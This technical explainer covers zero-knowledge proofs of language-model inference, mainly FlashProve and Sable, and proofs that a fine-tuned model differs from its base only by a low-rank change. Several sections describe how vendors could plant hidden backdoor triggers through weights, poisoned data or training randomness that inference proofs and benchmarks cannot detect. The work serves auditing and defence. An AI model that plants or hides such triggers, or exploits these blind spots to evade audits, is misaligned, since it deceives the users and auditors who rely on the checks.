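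A proof of this relation identifies the model only by its commitment C. If the client gets C from the server it wants to check, the server can commit to a model that takes less compute and then prove true statements about it. In *Sable*'s design, the client takes C from a public registry, along with a hash of the constants outside the weights, such as rounding rules and lookup tables. The client also converts the text to tokens itself, and it needs the complete sequence, including any instructions the server puts before the user's prompt. If the server hides one of these instructions, the model has read a different sequence from the client's x, and the client rejects the proof.

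### One request through a proving system

Suppose a hospital asks for a summary of a patient's notes, and the vendor runs Qwen2.5-32B, one of *Sable*'s test models. Before serving anyone, the vendor converts the weights to 8-bit integers and commits to them. Every later proof refers to this same commitment.

The model must then run in integer arithmetic too. Floating-point results depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change with the number of requests it processes together. A single rounding difference can change a token, and the model then generates every later token from different text. So the vendor has no single function F_W to prove anything about until every rounding is specified.

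Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, and each layer receives 5,120 integers for every token. In *Sable*, these integers have 24 bits and represent multiples of 1/1,024. Before a matrix multiplication, the layer divides each row by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127, then rounds. The row (3000, −1300, 500) becomes (94, −41, 16) with a divisor of 32, because dividing by 16 would make the first entry 187.5, which is too large. The products of these small integers with the 8-bit weights are exact, and the layer applies the scale afterwards, rounding the sum once.

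Attention requires table lookups as well as sums of products. The layer first computes an integer score for each pair of tokens. It subtracts every score in a row from the largest one and looks up the difference in a table of exponentials, where a difference of zero gives 1,024 and larger differences give smaller numbers. The layer uses these numbers to weight the earlier tokens in an average, and divides by the total weight using a table of reciprocals. The rest of the layer consists of three more matrix products and another table for the non-linear function. *Sable* defines each step so that only one result satisfies the equations, so a dishonest prover cannot choose how to round.

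The vendor generates the whole reply before proving any of it. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the prover can run the prompt and the finished reply through the network in one pass and get the scores for every token at once. It then proves the layers in reverse order, from layer 64 down to the tokens, using chained sumchecks and lookups. It keeps the intermediate values of one layer at a time and recomputes the others when needed. In *NanoZK* (2026), the prover can instead handle the layers independently, in any order and on separate machines. It links their proofs with a chain of hashes, which must be computed in sequence but takes under a millisecond per layer.

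At the end, the prover opens the commitment to the weights at the points that the sumchecks require. The hospital's software compares C and the policy with the registry, recomputes every challenge and checks the openings. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, *Sable*'s prover takes 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, and the verifier takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

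### From GPT-2 to models with 400 billion weights

Five years ago, proofs of this kind covered only small networks. zkCNN, which Liu, Xie and Zhang published in 2021, used sumcheck to prove the convolutions in image classifiers. ZKML (2024) took a more general approach, translating models from the TensorFlow format into circuits for the existing proof system Halo2. Song reports that ZKML took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights.

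Sun, Li and Zhang designed zkLLM (2024) for language models. It uses sumcheck for matrix operations, a lookup argument for non-linear functions and a separate protocol for attention, and it proved an inference of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 in 803 seconds on one A100 graphics card. zkGPT (2025) cut the time to prove a GPT-2 inference to about 22 seconds on a CPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, describes DeepProve, an open-source framework that combines techniques from zkLLM and zkGPT, but classifies such systems as early-stage infrastructure for language models.

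zkLLM and zkGPT hide the weights, and their proofs are public. But *Sable* points out that both approximate the non-linear functions without fixing the exact integer behaviour of the model that a provider serves. Someone who accepts such a proof knows that the committed weights produced the output under some approximation of the model. This matters little for the research question of how fast a prover can run. It matters much more for a hospital that wants to know whether the text on its screen came out of the model.

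### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code under an open-source licence. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* notes that this research prototype is described in its repository as an unmaintained research artefact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial services. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the uses Anthropic has in mind. Independent evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one on sale, companies could detect a compromised server, developers could prove that a particular model carried out a safety analysis, and regulators could require providers to serve only approved models.

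Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, using a 4-bit version of the weights that a third party had released. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. It has 400.7 billion weights, of which a token uses 16.15 billion. The prover's work grows with the number of weights a token uses, which is a large part of why it can handle a model of this size. The prover reads the weights from main memory one layer at a time, so it needs only one H100 card with 80 GB of its own memory, in a machine with about 290 GB of main memory.

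Each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights, so the provider must periodically repeat the 39-minute commitment step. *Sable* reports that one commitment serves at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports speeds from the project's own performance guide. The prover handles 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, each 1,024 tokens long, and finishes a batch in 221 to 226 seconds. A single request runs at 17 tokens per second, so its proof takes about a minute. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second but are unreliable on an 80 GB card. The client can check each 18.78 MB proof without a graphics card, in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

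The rate of 111 tokens per second counts every token that goes through the network, including the prompt. Under the default policy, a FlashProve proof checks only one output token, the greedy choice that follows the 1,024-token window, so one H100 certifies an output token about every nine seconds. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser criterion than the greedy choice. Ticong reports that this policy runs at the same speed, which makes sense because the network's single pass already produces the scores for every position. A client has to know which policy a proof used, since a proof that checks one position gives no assurance about the other tokens in the reply.

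Anthropic compared the prover with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time across runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The comparison covers only prompt processing, which uses less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the ratio to a complete service would be lower. Even so, few providers would prove every reply with that much overhead. Proving a random 1% of requests would add about 72% to the GPU time for prompt processing, and it would deter cheating only if the provider had to commit to each reply before learning whether that reply must be proved.

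Earlier systems were much slower on the same model. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token, according to an Anthropic figure reported by Infobae. By these figures FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster in batches and 900 times faster on a single request. Anthropic is describing a competing system here, and the two measurements may differ in hardware or in what each proof covers.

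The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, which is closer to FlashProve's speed, but with a different model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes these as alpha results on a single H100, with a window of 16,000 tokens and integer matrix products. Attestable calls both the window and the integer products temporary limitations. The window is about 16 times as long as FlashProve's, so Attestable's system may be more practical. Outsiders can't test this because the company has not published its code.

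*Sable* is the most useful comparison because its code and measurements are public, and because it made nearly the opposite choices.

| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion weights active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, all weights active |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |
| Longest sequence | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 111 tokens/s in batches of 24 | 44 tokens/s for one sequence of 4,096 |
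| Proof size | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Check on one processor core | 21 s | 19 s |
| Proving time against ordinary computation | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Output checked by default | One token | Whole reply, including where it stops |
| Random sampling | Not checked | Checked |
| Protocol proved in Lean | Yes | No |

The overhead figures in the table have different baselines. *Sable* compares its prover with its own engine for the integer model, while FlashProve's team compared theirs with a commercial-grade serving program. Per active weight and token, *Sable* reports about the same speed for the two provers on its dense models. On its mixture-of-experts model, *Sable*'s prover is 6 to 11 times slower than FlashProve.

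### What the Lean proofs cover

Anthropic's team wrote FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and used it to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow and serves as a reference. A separate C++ verifier is meant for everyday use and has no such guarantee. According to Help Net Security, the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

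Agreement on test proofs is good evidence against ordinary programming errors but gives less assurance against an attacker, who would search for the rare proof on which the two programs differ. An auditor with a lot at stake can also run the Lean verifier, which takes longer.

A Lean theorem also applies only to the definitions written in Lean. If the theorem's definition of the model left out a layer, the proof would still be correct, but about a different model. Anthropic acknowledges that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system and does not promise that they match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the repository includes an interactive tool to help. Infobae reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped optimise the system, which is why the company included statements that people can audit.

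The prover has no formal backing, but this matters less for the client than for the provider. Soundness has to hold against a prover that runs any software, so a bug in Anthropic's prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement. The bug could harm the provider, because a faulty prover might fail on honest replies or leak the weights by reusing random numbers that should be fresh. Song notes another gap that affects the provider. The Lean proof of zero-knowledge covers a single request, while FlashProve proves requests in batches, and nobody has yet formalised zero-knowledge for the batch.

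### Replies that fall outside the certificate

The 1,024-token limit, roughly 750 English words for the prompt and reply together, excludes most real use. A patient's notes can easily be longer. The vendor can't solve this by splitting the notes into windows and proving each one, because every token of a summary depends on all the text before it, and separate windows are a different computation. Proofs can cover longer sequences, though. The number of token pairs in attention grows with the square of the length, but *Sable*'s time rose only from 92.5 to 398 seconds when the sequence grew from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. At the longer length, attention accounted for about half the work.

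The mismatch between integer and floating-point arithmetic is more serious. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, and none matched the integer model's top token at every position. They scored the replies directly without running the full cryptographic check, but under the strict policy an honest provider could not have proved any of them.

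Occasional differences in single tokens can explain this result. *Sable* cites FlashProve's own measurement that the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match in full about once in 1,100 tries. The two versions can therefore be close in quality and still almost never produce the same long reply, so a failed proof is weak evidence that the provider switched models.

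A provider could respond by serving the integer model itself, with some loss of quality. *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 8.3% higher than the 16-bit original. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions stay within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such losses might be acceptable for a hospital, but the provider would have to give up the floating-point software and hardware features that make serving cheap.

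FlashProve's looser policy tolerates some tokens that are not the integer model's first choice. Ticong observes that acceptance then depends on the configured limits and does not establish how the text was produced. A smaller model that usually agrees with the large one might stay within generous limits, and a person could edit a reply without exceeding them. The policy's assurance is therefore statistical and needs to be measured against realistic substitutes.

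Song's system leaves the floating-point service unchanged. It checks individual operations against the engine's recorded inputs and allows each one a margin for rounding. Because every check starts from recorded values, errors don't build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, it accepted all 1.85 million blocks of honest computation. However, it checks only a random sample of operations.

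Song also identifies a leak in systems that use an integer stand-in for the original computation. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof because the two versions disagree, each failure reveals one bit about the hidden computation. A client that sends enough requests can learn from the pattern of failures, even if every proof it receives is perfectly zero-knowledge.

Most chat services draw tokens at random, but FlashProve's strict policy assumes greedy decoding, so a provider could claim that any odd reply was an unlucky draw. *Sable* prevents this by deriving each draw from the seed, so that exactly one token is correct at every position. The server can still refuse to answer until a client's fresh random number yields a reply the provider wants, and the client's main defence is to count refusals. FlashProve also lacks a stopping rule, so if the provider cuts a reply short,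 the truncated reply still verifies.

FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, so a vendor that considers the number of layers or experts a trade secret would have to disclose it. Song gives this as a reason to hide the architecture too, although the current version of Song's system still publicly fixes a rough size. A public architecture can also mislead customers, who may assume that a large one means they are getting a large model. In the Hollow-LLM attack, which Gong, Liu and Li published in 2026, a provider fills a large architecture with zeros or specially structured weights that make most of the computation trivial. The proofs are valid because the outputs do come from the committed weights, so customers are protected only if they have an independent reason to trust C.

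Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights, a problem the first version does not address. The zero-knowledge theorem covers the contents of the proof but not its timing, which the simulator does not have to reproduce. Song requires that the size of a proof, its arrival time and any failure to produce it be independent of the secrets, which in practice means padding proofs to a fixed size and releasing them on a schedule.

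### Proving a benchmark score

A single certified reply tells an auditor little about a model's quality. But the auditor can ask for a proof about many inputs at once, with a public set S of questions and answers and a claimed score s:

```
R_score = { (C, S, s ; W, r) :
            C = Com(W; r),
            F_W gives the right answer to at least s questions in S }
```

zkCNN already included proofs of accuracy as well as of single predictions. South and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into attestations that a model with fixed secret weights reached a stated level of performance or fairness on a public dataset. The proof can reveal the total and keep the individual answers secret.

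It is now practical to prove a model's score on a multiple-choice test. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, each answered with one letter, which suits FlashProve's default of checking one token per request. One H100 would need about 36 hours if every question took up a full window. The proved score would be the integer model's, which might differ from the floating-point model's by a point or two.

The proof ties the score to C. Without it, a vendor could run the test on a strong model and sell a weaker one, or drop the questions that its model got wrong. If the hospital also receives inference proofs against the same C, it knows that the model answering its queries is the one the auditor tested. An auditor who only queries the vendor's service can't be sure of this, because the vendor could recognise the test and send those requests to a better model.

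A proved score measures the model's performance only on S. The vendor may have trained on the questions, or may have tried twenty test sets and published the best result. An auditor can deal with the first problem by choosing the questions after the vendor has committed, as in *zkLLMPoT*. If the auditor draws 1,000 fresh questions at random from a larger pool and the model answers 90% correctly, its true accuracy on the pool is probably within two points of 90%. This estimate doesn't cover questions outside the pool, which need a separate test.

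### Cheaper checks on a random sample

Full proofs cover every operation, but proving takes much less computation if the verifier accepts a sample. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover commits to all intermediate values in a Merkle tree and opens those along randomly chosen paths through the network. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Sampling does not guarantee that the verifier will detect a small change. Lim and Yong's 2026 system SLP, for example, proves 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2, so a false computation confined to one of the other 158 goes undetected. SLP's random choices must also come from outside the prover, because a prover that derived them from a hash could try a new set every 12.5 milliseconds until the sample missed the false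 block.

With k random samples, a provider that falsifies a share σ of the work escapes with probability (1 − σ)^k. By default, Song sets σ to one half and takes 105 samples in each of three groups, so a provider that falsifies more than half of the work has practically no chance of escaping. But a provider can falsify just under half of the computation in every response and pass each time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song designed the thresholds to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, and says the system does not try to prevent small changes to the output.

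## Why proofs of inference do not show how a model was changed

Suppose the hospital vendor publishes a commitment C1 to its adapted weights W1 in March, and the hospitals check every reply against C1. In June the vendor trains the model on newer notes, gets weights W2 and publishes C2. It can't prove new replies against C1, because binding prevents it from opening C1 to W2. It proves them against C2, and the proofs pass because the replies come from W2.

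Each proof shows that y = f_W(x) for the weights behind one commitment. The March proofs refer to C1 and the June proofs to C2, and none refers to both. So nothing the hospitals have checked limits how much W2 differs from W1. The June proofs would pass whether the vendor had made a rank-8 adjustment, stripped out the safety training or bought a different model of the same shape.

Collecting more proofs of inference doesn't help an auditor find out how the model was changed. Suppose the vendor has two candidates for June, an honest rank-8 update and a version with a hidden trigger, and both give the same reply to every question anyone asks. The commitment scheme is hiding, so their commitments look alike. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so a simulator could have produced each one from the commitment, the question and the reply alone. Therefore no efficient test on the contents of even a million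 such proofs can distinguish the two candidates. The auditor can learn something from the replies, but the proofs add only the assurance that the replies are genuine.

Inference proofs were mostly designed to counter a different threat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes two examples from Anthropic's announcement of FlashProve: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the reply. In both, somebody interferes with a model that the developer has honestly committed to. Song treats the provider as the adversary, but the cheats on Song's list (smaller models, coarser number formats, skipped layers, shortened context, altered hidden prompts, replayed answers) all depart from a configuration that the provider has already committed to. The vendor's June update does not, because the vendor commits to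 the new weights before using them.

### Comparing the commitments

The hospitals could refuse every commitment except C1. This would catch an undisclosed fine-tune, but it would also rule out every legitimate update. It would still leave the vendor's original adaptation unexamined, since W1 was already a changed version of the lab's W0.

Equal commitments show that the weights are the same, but unequal ones don't show that the weights differ. Two hiding commitments to the same weights differ whenever their random strings do, and a FlashProve provider has to recommit from time to time. Song's system uses one commitment for both the hidden prompts and the weights, so the identifier that clients see changes when the provider edits a prompt, and clients can't distinguish this from a change of weights. The one-time setup proof for each identifier shows only that the provider encoded the weights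 and settings correctly, and doesn't refer to any earlier identifier. A vendor could therefore introduce a fine-tuned model during one of these routine changes without clients being able to tell.

The vendor could rule this out by proving that C1 and C2 open to the same weights. That would itself be a difference proof, with zero as the permitted change.

### Testing the updated model

The auditor could instead query the new model and ask for a proof with every answer. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so there are more than 10^51 possible prompts of ten tokens, and the auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. If 10,000 random prompts produce no bad reply, the auditor can still be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of prompts from the same source would produce one. But the vendor can choose a trigger far rarer than that.

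Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't solve the problem either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can hide a trigger from any practical search. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier that also approves anyone who alters a few low-order digits of the application in a secret way, then sells applicants the service of making that alteration.

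The construction uses a digital signature scheme. Roughly, the altered classifier checks whether some low-order bits of the input form a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer only if they do. Making a valid signature requires the trainer's secret key, so someone who can only query the original and altered classifiers can't find an input on which they differ without breaking the signature scheme. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the backdoor can survive gradient updates, so further training may not remove it.

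An auditor with inference proofs is in the position that this theorem describes, able to ask questions and be certain that the answers come from the committed model, but unable to see the weights. The theorem is about classifiers, but researchers have since built a similar backdoor into the weights of a language model (Draguns and colleagues, 2024).

A proved benchmark score has the same limitation, because the altered classifier is as accurate as the original and its trainer could truthfully prove the same score for both. Proved tests can still detect changes that affect ordinary inputs. If the vendor had removed the model's safety training, for example, an auditor who drew fresh harmful requests after the vendor committed to W2 would probably see the model answer more of them than before.

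Even an auditor who has the weights can't always tell whether the trainer tampered with the model. For two simple kinds of learning (random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer), Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that are undetectable to someone who has the full model and the training data. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a training proof that accepted the trainer's own random numbers would still verify. To prevent this, the verifier could supply the random numbers, several servers could generate them jointly, or the trainer could prove that it had sampled them properly.

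This remedy works when the customer knows what training it wants and is only buying computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the provider also supplies the expertise, as the hospital vendor does by choosing the data and the procedure.

The more recent *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on what an attacker can achieve through data alone. It considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model the trigger's secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, a simple secret rule could be both planted and reconstructed, but training on poisoned examples failed to install a cryptographically hard one.

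Kaneko's defender, however, has the weights and a collection of labelled triggers, which the hospital auditor lacks. The result also does not cover triggers that the attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers. A training proof with controlled randomness would rule out both methods, so the vendor would have to plant its trigger through the training data, where it is harder to hide from someone who later obtains the weights.

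### Whether existing tools already suffice

One objection is that this is not a limitation of zero-knowledge proofs. As Peng and colleagues explain, general proof systems can handle any relation that can be written as an arithmetic circuit, and "W2 − W1 has rank at most 8" is such a relation. On this view, the auditor only needs to ask for a proof that uses a different circuit.

The objection is right about what is possible. One could even rewrite the inference relation so that it refers to the base model:

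```
R_adapted = { (C0, CL, x, y ; W0, B, A, r0, rL) :
              C0 = Com(W0; r0),  CL = Com((B, A); rL),
              y = f_{W0 + BA}(x) }
```

Here B and A are the LoRA matrices of all the attention layers. Their shapes limit the change to rank 8, so every certified reply would also show that the model is a rank-8 adaptation of the lab's W0. B and A are small, so this should add little computation to an inference proof. However, the vendor would have to run the model with B and A kept separate, and the method doesn't cover changes that lack this form. *ZKLoRA*, by Roy, Potash and Villagra, does part of this with a protocol for checking that someone's private LoRA weights work with the intended base model, but it doesn't restrict what the adaptation may change.

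So the gap lies in which statements people have built provers for. Peng and colleagues sorted 27 studies from 2017 to 2025 into proofs of training, testing and inference. A proof that two committed models differ by no more than a set limit fits none of these categories. Shang and colleagues argue that existing proofs of inference and training leave the update process unchecked. This is true of inference proofs, but proofs of LoRA training do connect the updated model to its starting point.

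The other part of the reply to the objection concerns proving time. Shang and colleagues report that Groth16, a general-purpose SNARK, needs more than 11 hours to prove a limit on the size of the change to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, while their special-purpose prototype needs 19 seconds. But Groth16 dates from 2016 and does slow elliptic-curve operations for every multiplication in the circuit. The statement essentially concerns the sum of 16.8 million squares, which a sumcheck handles in 24 rounds, so a newer general-purpose prover should come much closer to the prototype's time.

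A more practical obstacle is that inference systems commit to weights in a form chosen for inference. *Sable* rotates the weight matrices with a random orthogonal matrix, then stores them as 8-bit integers with a separate scale for each column. If an update makes the largest weight in a column bigger, the column's scale can double, and then nearly every integer in it changes. The rotation also spreads a change to one weight over many others, so an honest vendor that changed only a few weights couldn't prove it from these commitments. It would need a second commitment to the weights in their original form and a proof that the two commitments agree. Song's setup proof does something similar by showing that the integers used in proofs match the number format that the provider runs.

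### How much each proof has to cover

A difference proof has to account for every weight in both models, but only once per update, whereas each request needs a new inference proof. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two models have about 65 billion weights in total, roughly a ninth of the number of intermediate values that *Sable* commits to for one sequence of 16,384 tokens. This comparison ignores the work each number takes, which depends on the limit being proved.

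A proof of training has to cover far more than a proof of inference. At each step of fine-tuning, it must cover every intermediate value of the forward pass and every gradient from the backward pass, because a prover that could freely choose even one of them could steer the update. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total, and the proof fits on an 80 GB card only because the prover handles one layer at a time. They report that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, and a fine-tuning run can take thousands of steps.

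A difference proof therefore takes little enough computation to be required for every new commitment. In the June example, the registry that publishes the vendor's commitments could refuse to list C2 without one. It should require a proof against the lab's C0 as well as against C1, because small changes add up. In GPT-2, 96 successive rank-8 updates, each within the limit, could turn a 768 × 768 attention matrix into any other matrix of the same size.

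### Five cases

The table assumes that the auditor gets commitments from such a registry and that the vendor cannot forge proofs. It leaves out proofs of descent because the useful ones rely on limits like those in a difference proof or a training proof. The training column assumes a relation like the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which ties a released model to a public starting model, a committed dataset, a rule for choosing examples and the training settings. An auditor can use such a proof to catch a vendor that trained on data outside the committed set, but the proof doesn't show that the committed data are clean.

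| Case | Inference proof | Proved benchmark score | Difference proof | Training proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped model: a cheaper model answers in place of the committed one | Yes | No | No | No |
| Silent fine-tune: the vendor changes the weights without saying so | Only while clients insist on the old commitment | Only if the score changes | Yes, if the registry requires one and the change exceeds the limit | Yes, if the registry requires one |
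| Hidden trigger: a secret input pattern changes the model's behaviour | No | Only if a test question contains the trigger | Only if planting it exceeds the limit | Catches direct edits to the weights, and tampering with the random numbers if the verifier controls them, but not triggers learned from the data |
| Poisoned data: some training examples teach harmful behaviour | No | Only if the harm shows up on the test | Only if the resulting change exceeds the limit | Only if the examples are outside the committed dataset |
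| False claim of origin: the vendor names the wrong base model | No | No | Yes, if the limit is tight | Yes |

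## Proving that a weight change is low-rank or sparse

The difference-proof column of that table applies only if a vendor can prove a limit on W* − W0 without revealing either model. Shang and colleagues call this goal fine-tuning integrity and their protocols for it succinct model difference proofs. A system has fine-tuning integrity for a set F of permitted changes if any efficient prover has at most a negligible chance of passing the check when the committed weights differ by a change outside F. Honest changes inside F must pass, and the proof must reveal nothing about the weights except that the change is in F.

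The auditor builds F block by block. Each matrix has its own limit on the rank, number of changed entries, or overall size of its change, or on a combination of these. The vendor proves each block separately, and a Merkle tree joins the block commitments into one commitment for the whole model. The auditor also has to check the list of blocks against the architecture, because a matrix missing from the list has no limit.

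Shang and colleagues' threat model excludes faulty random numbers, timing leaks and badly chosen policies. If an auditor sets a rank limit of 700, for example, the proof will be valid but will establish almost nothing about the weight change.

### Testing the rank of a hidden matrix

A matrix has rank at most r exactly when it is a sum of r products, each of one column and one row. Take this weight change, whose second row is twice its first:

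```
Δ = [[3, 4],      =  (1, 2) as a column  ×  (3, 4) as a row
     [6, 8]]
```

To test it, Shang and colleagues turn the matrix into a polynomial in two variables. The entry in row i and column j, counting from 0, becomes the coefficient of X^i·Y^j. A column then becomes a polynomial in X and a row a polynomial in Y, so a matrix of rank 1 becomes a product of the two:

```
P(X, Y) = 3 + 4Y + 6X + 8XY = (1 + 2X)(3 + 4Y)

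At (5, 7), modulo 97:
   matrix side    3 + 28 + 30 + 280 = 341 = 50
   factor side    (1 + 10)(3 + 28)  = 341 = 50     accept

With 9 in place of 8:
   matrix side    3 + 28 + 30 + 315 = 376 = 85     reject
```

The vendor commits to W0, W* and the factors before it learns the point (5, 7). No other factors would work for the altered matrix, because the rows (3, 4) and (6, 9) are not proportional. Whatever factors the vendor commits to, the two sides are different polynomials of total degree at most 2, so by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma they agree on at most 2/97 of the points.

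For a 768 × 768 attention matrix and rank 8, the weight change is a sum of eight products f_k(X)·g_k(Y). A LoRA vendor already has these polynomials, since the f_k encode the columns of B and the g_k encode the rows of A. The total degree is at most 1,534, so in a 255-bit field a false claim passes with probability about 2^−244. The verifier checks 18 opened values, two for the models and 16 for the factors. With KZG commitments, the openings take a few kilobytes, and they are no larger for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of the same rank.

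Δ has rank at most 8 exactly when Δ = BA for some B with eight columns and A with eight rows. A vendor can therefore prove the rank bound with the sumcheck for matrix products, which has only three rounds because the summation index runs from 0 to 7. This sumcheck works with Hyrax or hash-based commitments, so the vendor can avoid KZG's secret setup.

Either way, the test establishes the rank modulo the prime, which can be lower than the true rank. In the toy field, 105 is the same as 8, so [[3, 4], [6, 105]] passes as a matrix of rank 1. A range check on the entries rules this out. A matrix has rank above 8 exactly when one of its 9 × 9 determinants is non-zero. If every entry is smaller than 2^24, no such determinant can reach 2^231, so a non-zero one can't become zero modulo a 255-bit prime, and the two ranks agree whenever one of them is at most 8. This argument fails for the 31-bit primes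 that faster systems use, so there the auditor also needs tighter bounds on B and A.

### What the opened values give away

In the example, the verifier learns that the factors take the values 11 and 31 and that the matrix polynomial takes the value 50. Anyone who suspects that the vendor's change is [[3, 4], [6, 8]] can test the guess by evaluating it at (5, 7) and comparing the result with 50. In a 255-bit field, a match leaves virtually no doubt. A plain hash is unsuitable as a hiding commitment for the same reason.

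The rank test is not zero-knowledge by the simulator definition, because the prover opens all 18 values in the clear and no simulator could produce the right value of W* at a random point without knowing W*. Shang and colleagues derive zero-knowledge for the test from the hiding property of the commitments and the zero-knowledge of the opening proofs. But hiding doesn't protect a value that the prover then opens, as Liao and colleagues make explicit when they define a hiding commitment as one that reveals nothing beyond the opened evaluations.

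Repeated proofs leak more. Each f_k has 768 coefficients, so an auditor who collected 768 proofs about the same factors, each at a different point, could reconstruct f_k by interpolation. A vendor can scramble the factors for each proof by replacing B and A with BM and M^−1·A, where M is a random invertible 8 × 8 matrix, since the product is still BA. Each proof would still leak the two values of the models.

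Masking all 18 values solves the problem. The vendor commits to each value, proves that the commitment matches the polynomial, and proves that the committed values satisfy the equation. For each matrix, this adds eight multiplications between hidden numbers, which is negligible compared with the work of committing to the model. Shang and colleagues' sparse protocol already does this by having the prover commit to the result of each random check instead of sending it.

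### Rounding destroys low rank

The exact rank test has a more serious problem with real models, because rounding raises the rank. For example, rounding the rank-1 matrix [[0.3, 0.4], [0.6, 0.8]] to the nearest quarter gives [[0.25, 0.5], [0.5, 0.75]], which has rank 2.

A vendor can keep its conversion to field elements exact by encoding B and A as integers, but that doesn't help if it rounds the weights before they reach the proof system, as most vendors do. After training a LoRA adapter, vendors usually merge it by adding BA to W and storing the sum in the base model's number format, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The weights they ship are round(W + BA).

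Unquantised language models usually use the BF16 format, which keeps 8 significant bits. As *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains, the BF16 numbers next to a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away, so rounding erases any change smaller than |w|/512. A change of 0.00001 has no effect on a weight larger than about 0.004. In one component of the robot-control model SmolVLA, 88% of the weights are larger than that.

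In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured how much of a LoRA adapter's change was lost to rounding in Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. The median entry of the trained change was 1.5% of one rounding step, and merging the adapter into BF16 changed only 2.6% of the entries. The stored change had 34% of the trained change's norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and its cosine similarity with the trained change was about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction. In NVIDIA's compressed release of the model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, 93% of the norm was lost.

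This adapter was deliberately tiny, and larger ones lose less. In the same training run, the share of the norm that survived rose from 7% after five steps to 38% at the end. But the surviving change still isn't low-rank, because whether an entry changes depends on the size of the base weight at that position, which is unrelated to the pattern in BA. In a 768 × 768 matrix, 2.6% of the entries is about 20 scattered entries per row, which almost certainly gives a rank close to 768.

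*Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (2025) measured the effect of a similar operation. It combined eight image models, each fine-tuned with a rank-16 LoRA, so the combined change should have had rank 128, and with most merging methods it did. One method, TIES, trims individual entries of each change before combining them, and its result had an average rank of 766.25 out of a possible 768.

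Rounding the merged weights raises the rank of the change to nearly the maximum, so an honest vendor that merged a rank-8 adapter would fail the rank-8 test. Shang and colleagues suggest allowing twice the training rank when the auditor doesn't know the method in advance, but the vendor would still fail at rank 16. A limit high enough for the vendor to pass would exclude almost no changes.

### Proving the rounding as well

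One remedy is to prove that the change is low-rank apart from rounding, with a limit on the error in every entry:

```
W* − W0 = BA + E,    |E_ij| ≤ half the rounding step of entry (i, j)
```

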